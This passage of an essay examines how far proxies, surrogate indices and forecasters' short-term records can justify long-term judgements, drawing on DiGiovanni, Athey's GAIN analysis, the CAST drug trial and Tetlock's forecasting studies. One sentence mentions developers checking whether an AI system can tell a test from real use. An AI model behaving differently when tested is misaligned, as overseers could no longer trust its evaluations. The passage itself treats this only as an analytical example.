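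Norton agrees with Clifton and DiGiovanni that a track record needs outside support, but they end the chain of reasons with general principles such as Occam's razor. Norton thinks that when scientists appeal to simplicity, they are really relying on facts about the subject they are studying. They learned these facts through other inductions, which depended on other facts. He argues that Hume's problem does not arise for this account of induction, because it has no universal rule to justify. A critic can still ask how the first of these inductions was possible.

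### When intuition becomes reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback.

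Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some recognise an infection in a premature baby before blood tests confirm it, because infections produce subtle signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters do not meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel just as sure when the conditions are absent.

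In one story, a physician in the early twentieth century often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Judged by the proxy of correct predictions, he was doing well, even though he was harming his patients. A longer record would only have made his colleagues more confident in him. To discover the problem, they needed to know how he was getting his results.

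DiGiovanni (2026) says in *Cluelessness* that we can trust intuition to compare two strategies if we deeply understand the mechanisms that determine their consequences and have succeeded consistently in similar contexts. The first condition is stricter than Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which a nurse may meet without being able to explain which signs she noticed. For everyday problems, though, DiGiovanni thinks a consistent record is enough without an understanding of the mechanisms, provided we have no particular reason to think the new case is different.

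If a record counts until someone finds a relevant difference, it is up to the critic to find one, and in ordinary life we rarely need a separate reason to expect past success to carry over. DiGiovanni thinks the critic can easily find a difference when the goal is to do the most good for everyone, including people and animals in the distant future. The outcome may depend on superintelligent AI and the settlement of space, which nobody has experienced. He adds that people with such goals have often discovered that an action that looked good was harmful.

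### Extrapolating from the altruist of 1800

DiGiovanni applies the same test to Tomasik's altruist of 1800, who might have guessed that peace and reflection were worth promoting. He accepts the example as evidence but thinks it is quite weak. We can explain why peace and reflection helped over the next two centuries, because human welfare still depended mainly on human biology and on social and economic forces, despite all the surprises. We have no comparable explanation for why they would help if the result depends on how superintelligent systems settle other planets.

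Even within those two centuries, whether the record looks good depends on what we count. DiGiovanni points out that the stability and prosperity that helped people also made factory farming possible, so the record looks much worse if we include farmed animals. A Christian in 1800 who cared above all about saving souls might see the spread of modern philosophy as a calamity. We also don't know what would have happened otherwise, since ambitious philosophical ideas inspired some twentieth-century dictators. To call the example a success, we have to choose a goal and a reference class ourselves.

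Defenders of Karnofsky's cluster thinking give more weight to the models least likely to omit something important. DiGiovanni replies that we still need to know how well the best of these models deals with what it omits. If all of them leave out the same unfamiliar mechanisms, choosing the least bad one does not help much.

DiGiovanni suggests looking for the missing reason by comparing forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often people have overturned earlier conclusions. If a method were only slightly less accurate in the fields with the most upheavals, we would have some reason to expect it to hold up reasonably well through another. The evidence would still come from fields where somebody eventually learned the answers, but it would test how well success carries over, which an ordinary track record does not.

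### Nobody has eaten this sandwich before

Dickens objects that this reasoning would also undermine decisions that everyone considers reasonable. To illustrate his conditions, DiGiovanni had argued that we do not worry that a sandwich will kill us in some way we have never imagined, because we know how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches safely. Dickens replies that this knowledge cannot rule out a mechanism we have not thought of, since by definition it does not include that mechanism. That leaves only the record of other sandwiches, which supports his earlier point that we already rely on imperfect comparisons.

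The AI researcher Richard Ngo has similarly objected that even in fairly simple problems, people lack precise models and overlook possibilities, yet we do not conclude that they have no idea what to do. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree, and that we cross a principled threshold when the comparison between two actions depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in unknown details.

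Some invented numbers illustrate the threshold. Suppose eating a sandwich is worth 1 point and dying is worth −1 million. Reasonable people might put the chance that the sandwich is deadly in some unimagined way anywhere between one in a billion and one in ten million. The expected value of eating it is then between 0.9 and 0.999 points, so everyone in that range should eat it. Suppose instead that a policy would raise the chance of a very good future by 1 to 3 percentage points, but its side effects would raise the chance of an equally bad one by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. The net effect is between −3 and +2.5 percentage points, so whether the policy looks good depends on which numbers we pick from those ranges.

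Dickens asks how we can know that the sandwich's range is so narrow. Nobody has worked through every reasonable model of eating a sandwich, and he says he cannot prove that its unimagined effects have a probability below 5%. If DiGiovanni can rely on an informal judgement here, Dickens sees no reason why he himself cannot rely on one about the far future.

He is right that no proof is available, but there is better evidence for the narrow range than he allows, because every sandwich anyone has eaten was new at the time. People have tested the step from old sandwiches to new ones billions of times, with different breads, fillings and kitchens, so they have a record of success carrying over as well as a record of success. Sellers and doctors would notice if that success stopped carrying over. Nobody has completed even one test of the step from good near-term results to good results over the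 whole future.

This answer is harder to apply to cases between the two extremes. A family deciding in the 1700s whether to emigrate to America had only one attempt and little experience of anything similar. Most of us would say they could still have good reasons to go or stay. DiGiovanni is prepared to doubt this, depending on how far into the future they wanted things to go well. His doubt is plausible if they cared about their descendants in 2026, but much less so if they cared about the next ten years. Letters from earlier emigrants, and what they already knew about farming, disease and debt, could help them understand some of the mechanisms that would affect those ten years, even though they had no record of success of their own.

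Dickens's objection succeeds against the demand for a separate reason if that reason must not rely on induction. Nobody could then give one even for a decision about a sandwich, and we could not justify any decision. But Clifton and DiGiovanni need only the weaker claim that the reason must come from outside the record in question, and the coin game supports that claim. In that game, the learner's expected regret after a hundred successes can still be anywhere from 0 to T/2, depending on a probability that the learner cannot work out from the old results or the new signals. However, Clifton and DiGiovanni have not shown that this probability is always too uncertain to use. DiGiovanni's threshold depends on which ways of filling in the details count as reasonable, and he has no formal method for deciding that.

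## The case for bridging the gap with stated assumptions

Statisticians often face a milder form of this problem, because many trials end long before the outcomes that matter occur. They write down the assumptions they need to infer the final outcome from the early results, calculate what follows, and test as much of this as their data allow. On this view, inferring an outcome from a proxy is legitimate as long as the assumptions are explicit. Anyone who rejects the conclusion can then say which assumption they reject. In the coin game, for example, a statistician would state q and report how the expected regret changes with it.

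### The surrogate index

The surrogate index of Athey and colleagues is the best-known method of this kind. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls it the modern standard for estimating long-term effects from short-term results.

Suppose a school district gives a random group of eight-year-olds smaller classes and wants to know how this will affect their earnings at thirty. The experiment records each pupil's class size and test scores, but the pupils have no earnings yet. Older records contain former pupils' test scores and later earnings, but not their class sizes. The district can combine the two datasets in three steps.

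1. In the older records, find the average earnings of people with each combination of scores. This function from scores to expected earnings is the surrogate index.
2. Apply the function to every pupil in the experiment, which gives each of them a predicted income.
3. Compare the average predicted income in small and ordinary classes. The difference is the estimated effect.

If, in the older records, each extra point in maths goes with $200 more a year and each extra point in reading with $300 more, a programme that raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2 has a predicted effect of 4 × $200 + 2 × $300, or $1,400 a year. The older records supply the weights, so the district doesn't have to decide how much reading matters compared with maths.

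### What has to be true

A is the treatment (1 for a small class, 0 for an ordinary one), S the proxies, Y the final outcome, and X what the researchers recorded about each person beforehand. G indicates whether a person comes from the experiment or the older records. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

The first assumption is random assignment:

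$$A \perp \big(Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1)\big) \mid X,\; G=\text{experiment}$$

Among pupils with the same background, being given a small class is unrelated to how well a pupil would have done in either kind of class, and a fair lottery guarantees this.

The second is surrogacy, which the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989:

$$A \perp Y \mid S,\; X,\; G=\text{experiment}$$

Among pupils with the same scores and background, those from small classes go on to earn the same, on average, as those from larger classes.

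The third is comparability:

$$G \perp Y \mid S,\; X$$

One assumption is that pupils in the experiment have the same earnings prospects as people in the older records with the same scores and background. Athey and colleagues say that researchers rarely stated this assumption, although their methods depended on it. The older records must also include people with scores like those in the experiment. If small classes raised scores above any in the records, there would be nobody to compare those pupils with.

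The experiment supplies P(s | a), the probability of each result on the proxy. Surrogacy removes a from the link between proxy and outcome, E(Y | s, a), and comparability allows us to take what remains from the older records. Leaving out X for simplicity, we get

$$E(Y \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a,\ \text{experiment})\; E(Y \mid s,\ \text{older records})$$

The district can estimate every term on the right from its data. If surrogacy or comparability is false, the calculation still produces a number, but only for the effect of small classes on *predicted* earnings, which are another proxy.

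### A treatment that works against its proxy

The method can get the sign of a treatment's effect wrong. Suppose the outcome is Y = S − 2A, where S is the proxy and A is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else. The treatment raises S by 1 but also directly lowers Y by 2, so its total effect on the outcome is −1. Nobody in the older records received the treatment, so in those records the outcome always equals the proxy. The index therefore predicts that the treatment will raise the outcome by 1.

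| Group | Average proxy | Predicted outcome | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Treated | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The index predicts a gain of 1, but the true effect is a loss of 1. Surrogacy fails because treated people do worse than untreated people with the same proxy. Strictly speaking, comparability fails too, since the older records include nobody who had the treatment. A larger sample would not reveal the error, because a harmless treatment with the same effect on the proxy would have produced the same data.

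The example also shows what we gain by stating the assumption. If the treatment's direct effect is d, the true effect is 1 + d, and the treatment does good as long as d is above −1. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that if comparability holds and the direct effect is never larger than c in either direction, the true effect lies within c of the index's estimate. A critic and a defender of the treatment can then argue about the size of c. If c has no limit and the outcome can take any value, the data cannot rule out any effect size. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) also works out which long-term effects remain possible when surrogacy fails, but it still assumes comparability.

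Direct effects often arise because researchers have measured too few proxies, as when they record test scores but not social skills. Adding proxies therefore makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who judges adverts by clicks. Clicks may predict sales well if most past adverts were informative, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. If the advertiser also records how long visitors stay on the website, the error will probably shrink.

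Surrogacy can also fail when something unobserved affects both the proxy and the outcome. Suppose past records show that unemployed people who found a job within three months worked 60% of the time over the next nine years, while the others worked 30%. Much of this difference may come from motivation, which helps people both to find a job and to keep one. A programme that pushes less motivated people into early jobs might raise their long-term employment only from 30% to 40%. An index built on the past records would predict a gain of 30 percentage points for these people, three times the true gain.

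### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a programme that seemed open to this objection. The programme, Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the 1980s, and the research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. Staff in Riverside County encouraged people to take any job they could find, while other counties emphasised training more.

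Athey and colleagues already had nine years of employment data, so they could hide part of it from themselves and check their prediction afterwards. They used Riverside as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. They used the 13,725 participants in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older records, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. The Riverside programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over the full nine years. The table shows what they would have estimated at earlier dates.

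| Quarters of data used | Estimate if the effect so far simply continued | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so projecting the early results forward would have greatly overstated the long-term effect. The index was close to the true effect after six quarters because its weights came from people whose later employment was already on record. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) uses the same trial to predict employment in the ninth year alone. Even with eight years of data, simple projection gave an estimate outside the 95% confidence interval for the true effect. A surrogate index became more accurate as the researchers added more quarters and more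 kinds of data.

The index's success is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the six that served as proxies. Those six account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. Still, the effect fell from an average of 11.7 points in the first six quarters to about 5.3 in the other thirty, and the index predicted most of that decline.

A standard error measures uncertainty from the limited sample and leaves out any doubt about surrogacy or comparability, so a small one can be misleading. With one quarter of data, shown in the first row of the table, the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3. Someone who took this at face value would have been almost certain that the effect was below 2 points. Athey and colleagues know that one quarter was too few here and six were enough because they could compare both predictions with the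 nine-year result.

They also used the hidden data to test the assumptions themselves. Among people with the same background and the same first six quarters, being in the programme changed employment over the nine years by only 0.4 points (standard error 0.8), which is consistent with surrogacy. With a single quarter as the proxy, the difference was 5.2 points. The data supported comparability less well. After six quarters of similar experience, employment was about 1.1 points lower among people in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

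The prediction may have stayed accurate because the index compares two groups within Riverside. If a weak local economy lowers everyone's employment by the same amount, the loss cancels out in the comparison. A failure of comparability biases the prediction only if the employment gap between the two places varies with the proxy, for example if an early job leads to steady work in Los Angeles but not in Riverside.

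The estimate nevertheless depends mostly on the assumptions. Athey and colleagues calculate that, without assuming surrogacy, the six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without assuming comparability, the range is from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. In both cases, the data alone do not show whether the programme helped or harmed people.

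Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in completed studies. Evaluators of the next job-training programme could then use the six-quarter index from GAIN. Their argument for that particular link assumption would rest on the index's track record in a reference class, job-training programmes, that others could inspect and dispute.

A weaker assumption is enough for someone who only has to choose between two actions. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, point out that a biased estimate leads to a bad choice only if it makes the worse action look better. They call the assumption that this never happens "sign preservation". They tested their approach on about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, some of whom received a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They used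 six months of data on payments and reading habits to predict long-term revenue and decide which subscribers should get the discount. A policy later learned from the actual long-term results did no better, within statistical error, than the one learned from the predictions.

Yang and colleagues describe comparability as a very strong assumption that is often not exactly true. In their example, only the most loyal subscribers normally read certain kinds of article. If a promotion persuades less loyal subscribers to read them too, the same reading habits no longer indicate the same loyalty. The estimated effect can still have the correct sign despite some errors of this kind, but in the worked example above the sign was wrong.

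### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which published its final results in 1991, showed how much harm a reversed sign can do. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system and cause extra beats. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts, these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a much more dangerous disturbance. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

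CAST tested this on people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before assigning anyone to a group, doctors tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats. The drugs had already succeeded on the proxy in every patient who entered the main trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of the patients on the drugs were alive after a year, compared with 95% on the placebo.

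The drugs appear to have had a lethal direct effect, like the treatment in the worked example. Two-thirds of the deaths were due to arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent. Extra beats may also be largely a symptom of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them leaves the damage in place. Neither problem would have been visible in records of untreated patients. If patients with fewer extra beats lived longer in those records, a surrogate index would have predicted that the drugs saved lives.

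Some philosophers conclude from CAST that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a reply by Bennett Holman, who argues that CAST cannot support such a general conclusion because drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence. Even if Holman is right, CAST counts against the view that a rough idea of the mechanism is enough to justify trust. The doctors had a rough idea of how the drugs worked, and each step in it was plausible, but it left out the drugs' other effects on the heart.

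Applying the trial's result to other patients also requires a link assumption. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, many doctors then avoided flecainide in patients with other heart conditions, such as thickened ventricles or stable coronary disease, though CAST had not studied them. The review calls this a major error of interpretation. Doctors who distrusted the drug in these patients were assuming comparability, just as they would have been if they had trusted it.

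Cancer researchers have enough completed trials to check many proxies at once. *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) collected 65 estimates of whether treatments with larger effects on a proxy, such as the time before a tumour grows, also had larger effects on survival. In 34 of the 65, the correlation was 0.7 or lower, which means that differences in the proxy explained at most about half the differences in survival. Only 15 reached 0.85. A proxy that works for one cancer therefore gives limited assurance that it will work for another, even though the outcome in both is survival and doctors measure it the same way.

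### What newer methods no longer require

Recent work weakens one assumption or another, but usually adds a different one. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) address hidden common causes, such as ability or motivation, by using two extra measurements that carry indirect information about them. In a job-training study, one could be a test that participants took before the training, and the other a later survey about their confidence in looking for work. The test must reflect ability without affecting who gets early jobs. The survey must add no information about later earnings once ability and early employment are taken into account. If both conditions hold and the measurements are informative enough, researchers can correct for ability without observing it.

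Hung and Chen tried this on Job Corps, an American training programme, and came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary surrogate index was biased. But they still assume that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. They call such an effect "fundamentally unidentified" because nobody in either dataset has both a known treatment and a known long-term outcome. They also assume that the outcome depends on the proxies and the hidden factor in the same way in both datasets.

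*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) combines the results of many past experiments to keep hidden common causes from biasing the index. In ordinary records, motivated people may both find early jobs and earn more later. In an experiment, a lottery changes how many people find early jobs without changing how motivated they are, so later earnings better show the effect of the early jobs themselves.

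Hartog and colleagues go further and drop surrogacy. They treat each past experiment as a single case with a series of early effects and one late effect. Using data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they predict the effect on day 55 from results in the first 20 days. For a new experiment, their method finds the past experiments with the most similar early effects, fits a line relating early effects to late ones, and uses it to predict the new experiment's late effect.

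This method could handle the treatment that raised its proxy by 1 and lowered the outcome by 1. If similar treatments had done the same in the past, it would predict another loss of 1, without anyone having to measure the direct effect. But Hartog and colleagues assume that the new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones, and choosing that population is the old problem of choosing a reference class. A new discount may well belong with past discounts, but the first feature of a completely new kind may not, even if its first 20 days look just like theirs.

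### When nobody has seen the outcome

All these methods need data that include the final outcome. The surrogate index needs them to learn the link between the proxies and that outcome, and Hartog and colleagues' method needs a collection of experiments that ran to the end. Researchers also need such data to test whether a method works. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022), for example, tests its estimators on a deliberately skewed sample of GAIN data and checks the results against the randomised trial.

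People can make long-term predictions without long-term data by assuming a formula, as Yang and colleagues note in discussing models of how long customers stay. If 5% of a newspaper's subscribers leave every month for three years, 16% will remain. If the rate falls to 2% after the first year, 33% will remain. The first year's data are the same in both cases, so the choice of formula determines the prediction.

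*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a more careful way to estimate effects without observing the final outcome. The researchers wanted to predict how permanent changes to the messaging app WeChat would affect users after an experiment ended. They modelled how users' behaviour changed over an early period, then applied the same model to predict behaviour in the next period.

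Suppose everyone opens an app 10 times a day at first. After a month, people with a new feature average 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 opens a day, and everyone else averages 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. Applying the same two rules for another month gives 10 and 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, so the feature's predicted effect grows from 1 to 1.8. But if the feature's novelty has worn off by the second month, its users will follow the other group's rule and average 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, so the true effect will be 0.8.

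Huang and colleagues therefore have to assume that different periods are comparable, whereas Athey and colleagues assumed that different groups of people were. In two experiments with more than a million users each, Huang and colleagues' method had about 60% less bias than two simpler ways of extrapolating. They could calculate the bias because both experiments ran long enough for them to observe the later outcomes.

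A surrogate index for a catastrophe that has never happened has to use an analogous outcome that people have observed, such as serious failures of less capable AI systems or accidents in other industries. The calculation is the same as before, but the result now depends entirely on comparability. In GAIN, comparability had to hold between one Californian county and three others, for the same outcome and the same programme, and it still failed a direct test. For a catastrophe, it has to hold between two different kinds of outcome, and nobody can test it directly until a catastrophe has occurred.

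In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a difficulty with all such substitutions. To learn from experiments on rats whether a chemical causes cancer in humans, we need to know that it acts on rats and humans in relevantly similar ways. But if we knew how it acts on humans, we would not need the experiments. Steel calls this the "extrapolator's circle".

He thinks scientists can often escape it by comparing only the stages of a mechanism where the two cases are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. An enzyme protects mice by neutralising the poison's dangerous form, and human livers do this far less effectively. Researchers can learn this from liver tissue, without exposing people to the poison, and the difference suggests that rats are the better guide to humans.

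Steel's solution works for aflatoxin because the crucial stage is visible in the target, and because biologists have compared the behavior of many other chemicals across species and so have some idea where differences tend to appear. Developers of AI systems can examine some early stages of a possible catastrophe, such as whether a system can tell a test from real use. But they have no completed cases to show which later stages matter, or where advanced systems tend to differ from simpler ones. So Clifton and DiGiovanni's demand for a reason from outside the record applies to comparability too, although it now concerns a specific claim about how two cases are alike.

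Stating that claim is useful even when nobody can test it. In the earlier comparison of two safety measures, A had the higher pass rate and was the safer choice unless a pass under A was more than about eleven times as dangerous as a pass under B. Two developers who disagree about the measures can ask whether that ratio is closer to 2 or to 20. The ratio may depend on whether they chose A because it scored well on the tests. They could also ask experienced forecasters to estimate it, as people do for the long-run results of experiments, but nobody could later check the estimates.

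## Whether forecasters who do well on short questions can be trusted on long ones

Experienced forecasters are an obvious choice for estimating what data cannot show, because many of them have records that anyone can check. The best known are "superforecasters", who have been unusually accurate on questions that could be settled within about two years. A government that trusts their forecasts about human extinction by 2100 is using this track record as a proxy, in the hope that people who are accurate on short questions are also accurate on long ones.

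### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ann gives a 30% chance of rain every day, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben says 60% on five days, including the three wet ones, and 0% on the other five. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are more useful because they separate the days when it might rain from the days when it won't.

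The Brier score rewards both abilities. For a forecast f, it is (f − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Over the ten days, Ann averages 0.21 and Ben 0.12.

If the true probability of an event is p, then

$$\text{expected score} = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

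The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, so forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

The Brier score penalizes errors about rare events very lightly. A forecaster who says 50% when the true probability is 60% incurs an average penalty of 0.01. Saying 0.1% when the true probability of a catastrophe is 1% adds only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much, but a government relying on that forecast would underestimate the danger tenfold. A good average Brier score is therefore almost no evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

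### Complicated questions and unfamiliar ones

Gregory Lewis, who disputes the view that we are clueless about the long-term effects of our actions, argues from geopolitics much as Dickens does. Skilled forecasters can estimate the month and year the war in Ukraine will end, sometimes without much thought, and their estimates on such questions are much better than chance.

DiGiovanni accepts that forecasters' intuitions capture complicated information more precisely than one might expect. But the long-run effects of a law on AI may depend on mechanisms unlike any that forecasters have dealt with, whereas the end of a war depends on fairly familiar social forces. The pseudonymous writer Violet Hour makes related points.

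DiGiovanni also notes that superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate. He thinks they would agree more closely if their intuitions could account for all the important mechanisms. With differences that large, many of the estimates must be badly wrong, though their median could still be close to the truth.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, is unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers when the arguments behind them don't persuade him, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. Predictions from earlier decades are a poor substitute for such a record. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that they were often too vague to score. Even a precise prediction can't be checked if nobody reliably collects the relevant statistics any more.

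### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

One small set of precise long-range forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected them in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to a larger study of political experts and had to wait until 2022 to score them all. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

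Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. In each case, some participants were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists. They spent about a minute on each country.

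The table gives their average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the score someone would have got by assigning every case a probability equal to how often such events turned out to occur, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
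| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In 25-year forecasts, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialists did no better than other forecasters on borders, where accuracy fell with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as it did in the nuclear forecasts.

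These results refute the most extreme sceptical claim, that nobody can predict anything in world politics 25 years ahead. They also fit the earlier argument about mechanisms. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that one might reproduce most of the specialists' nuclear forecasts by answering a few questions, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and whether alliances or sanctions could persuade it to stop. The answers in 1997 were still relevant in 2022, partly because the engineering needed to build a bomb had not changed. Political scientists have no comparable understanding of what makes borders change.

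However, the specialists' success in spotting proliferation is thin evidence, because only three of the candidates became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They extended a curve fitted to the decline in accuracy, and it implies that the nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century. This assumes that their accuracy won't fall faster than it did between 1988 and 2022.

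The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is much closer to the problem of forecasting catastrophes.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack had occurred by 2022, so the specialists had the better scores. But the two groups' forecasts for the whole century are almost the same, so those scores are little help in choosing between them. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse scores, because they had thought it less likely. Tetlock and colleagues conclude more generally that a sudden disaster will discredit the top forecasters whenever they took the risk less seriously than everyone else.

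They recommend the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score for such events. Lower scores are better under both rules. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.998, only slightly worse than the 0.903 of one who gave it 5%. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the two would score 6.9 and 3.0. The heavier penalty discourages careless use of very low probabilities. Until the catastrophe happens, though, the forecaster who said 0.1% will have the better score under both rules.

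### A tournament on human extinction

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to establish, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

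*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts on the subject and people with good forecasting records on other subjects gave estimates of extinction risk that differed by a factor of six. Four months of discussion did not materially move either group, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. A reader therefore has to choose which group to trust.

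The groups also differed in ways unrelated to knowledge or skill. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually worried. One commenter on the announcement said that some forecasters with excellent records, such as the Samotsvety group, give AI catastrophe a higher probability than the average superforecaster. Choosing different successful forecasters might therefore have produced a different answer.

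The wording of the question can matter even more. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even if the effect were a thousand times smaller for them, it would still distort their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

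By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and all 38 were short-term. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur.

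The forecasters' largest errors were about technology. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters did on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

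Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because some people's errors offset others'. It could not remove errors that most participants shared, such as underestimating AI.

The institute then found that the people with the best short-run scores held no distinctive view of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Someone who trusts the most accurate participants will therefore end up with much the same range of opinions as someone who trusts the least accurate. This does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, since nobody knows yet which long-run estimates are right.

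Tetlock and colleagues argue that we could ignore successful forecasters entirely only if we were certain of an abrupt break with the past. They are right that some weight is reasonable unless we expect the forecasters' skill to mislead us in the new setting. But track records help settle a disagreement only if the people with good records tend to take one side, and in this tournament they were spread across both.

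More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030, and others in 2050. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will show whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, but 2100 will still be more than half a century away.

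### Predicting the later results of experiments

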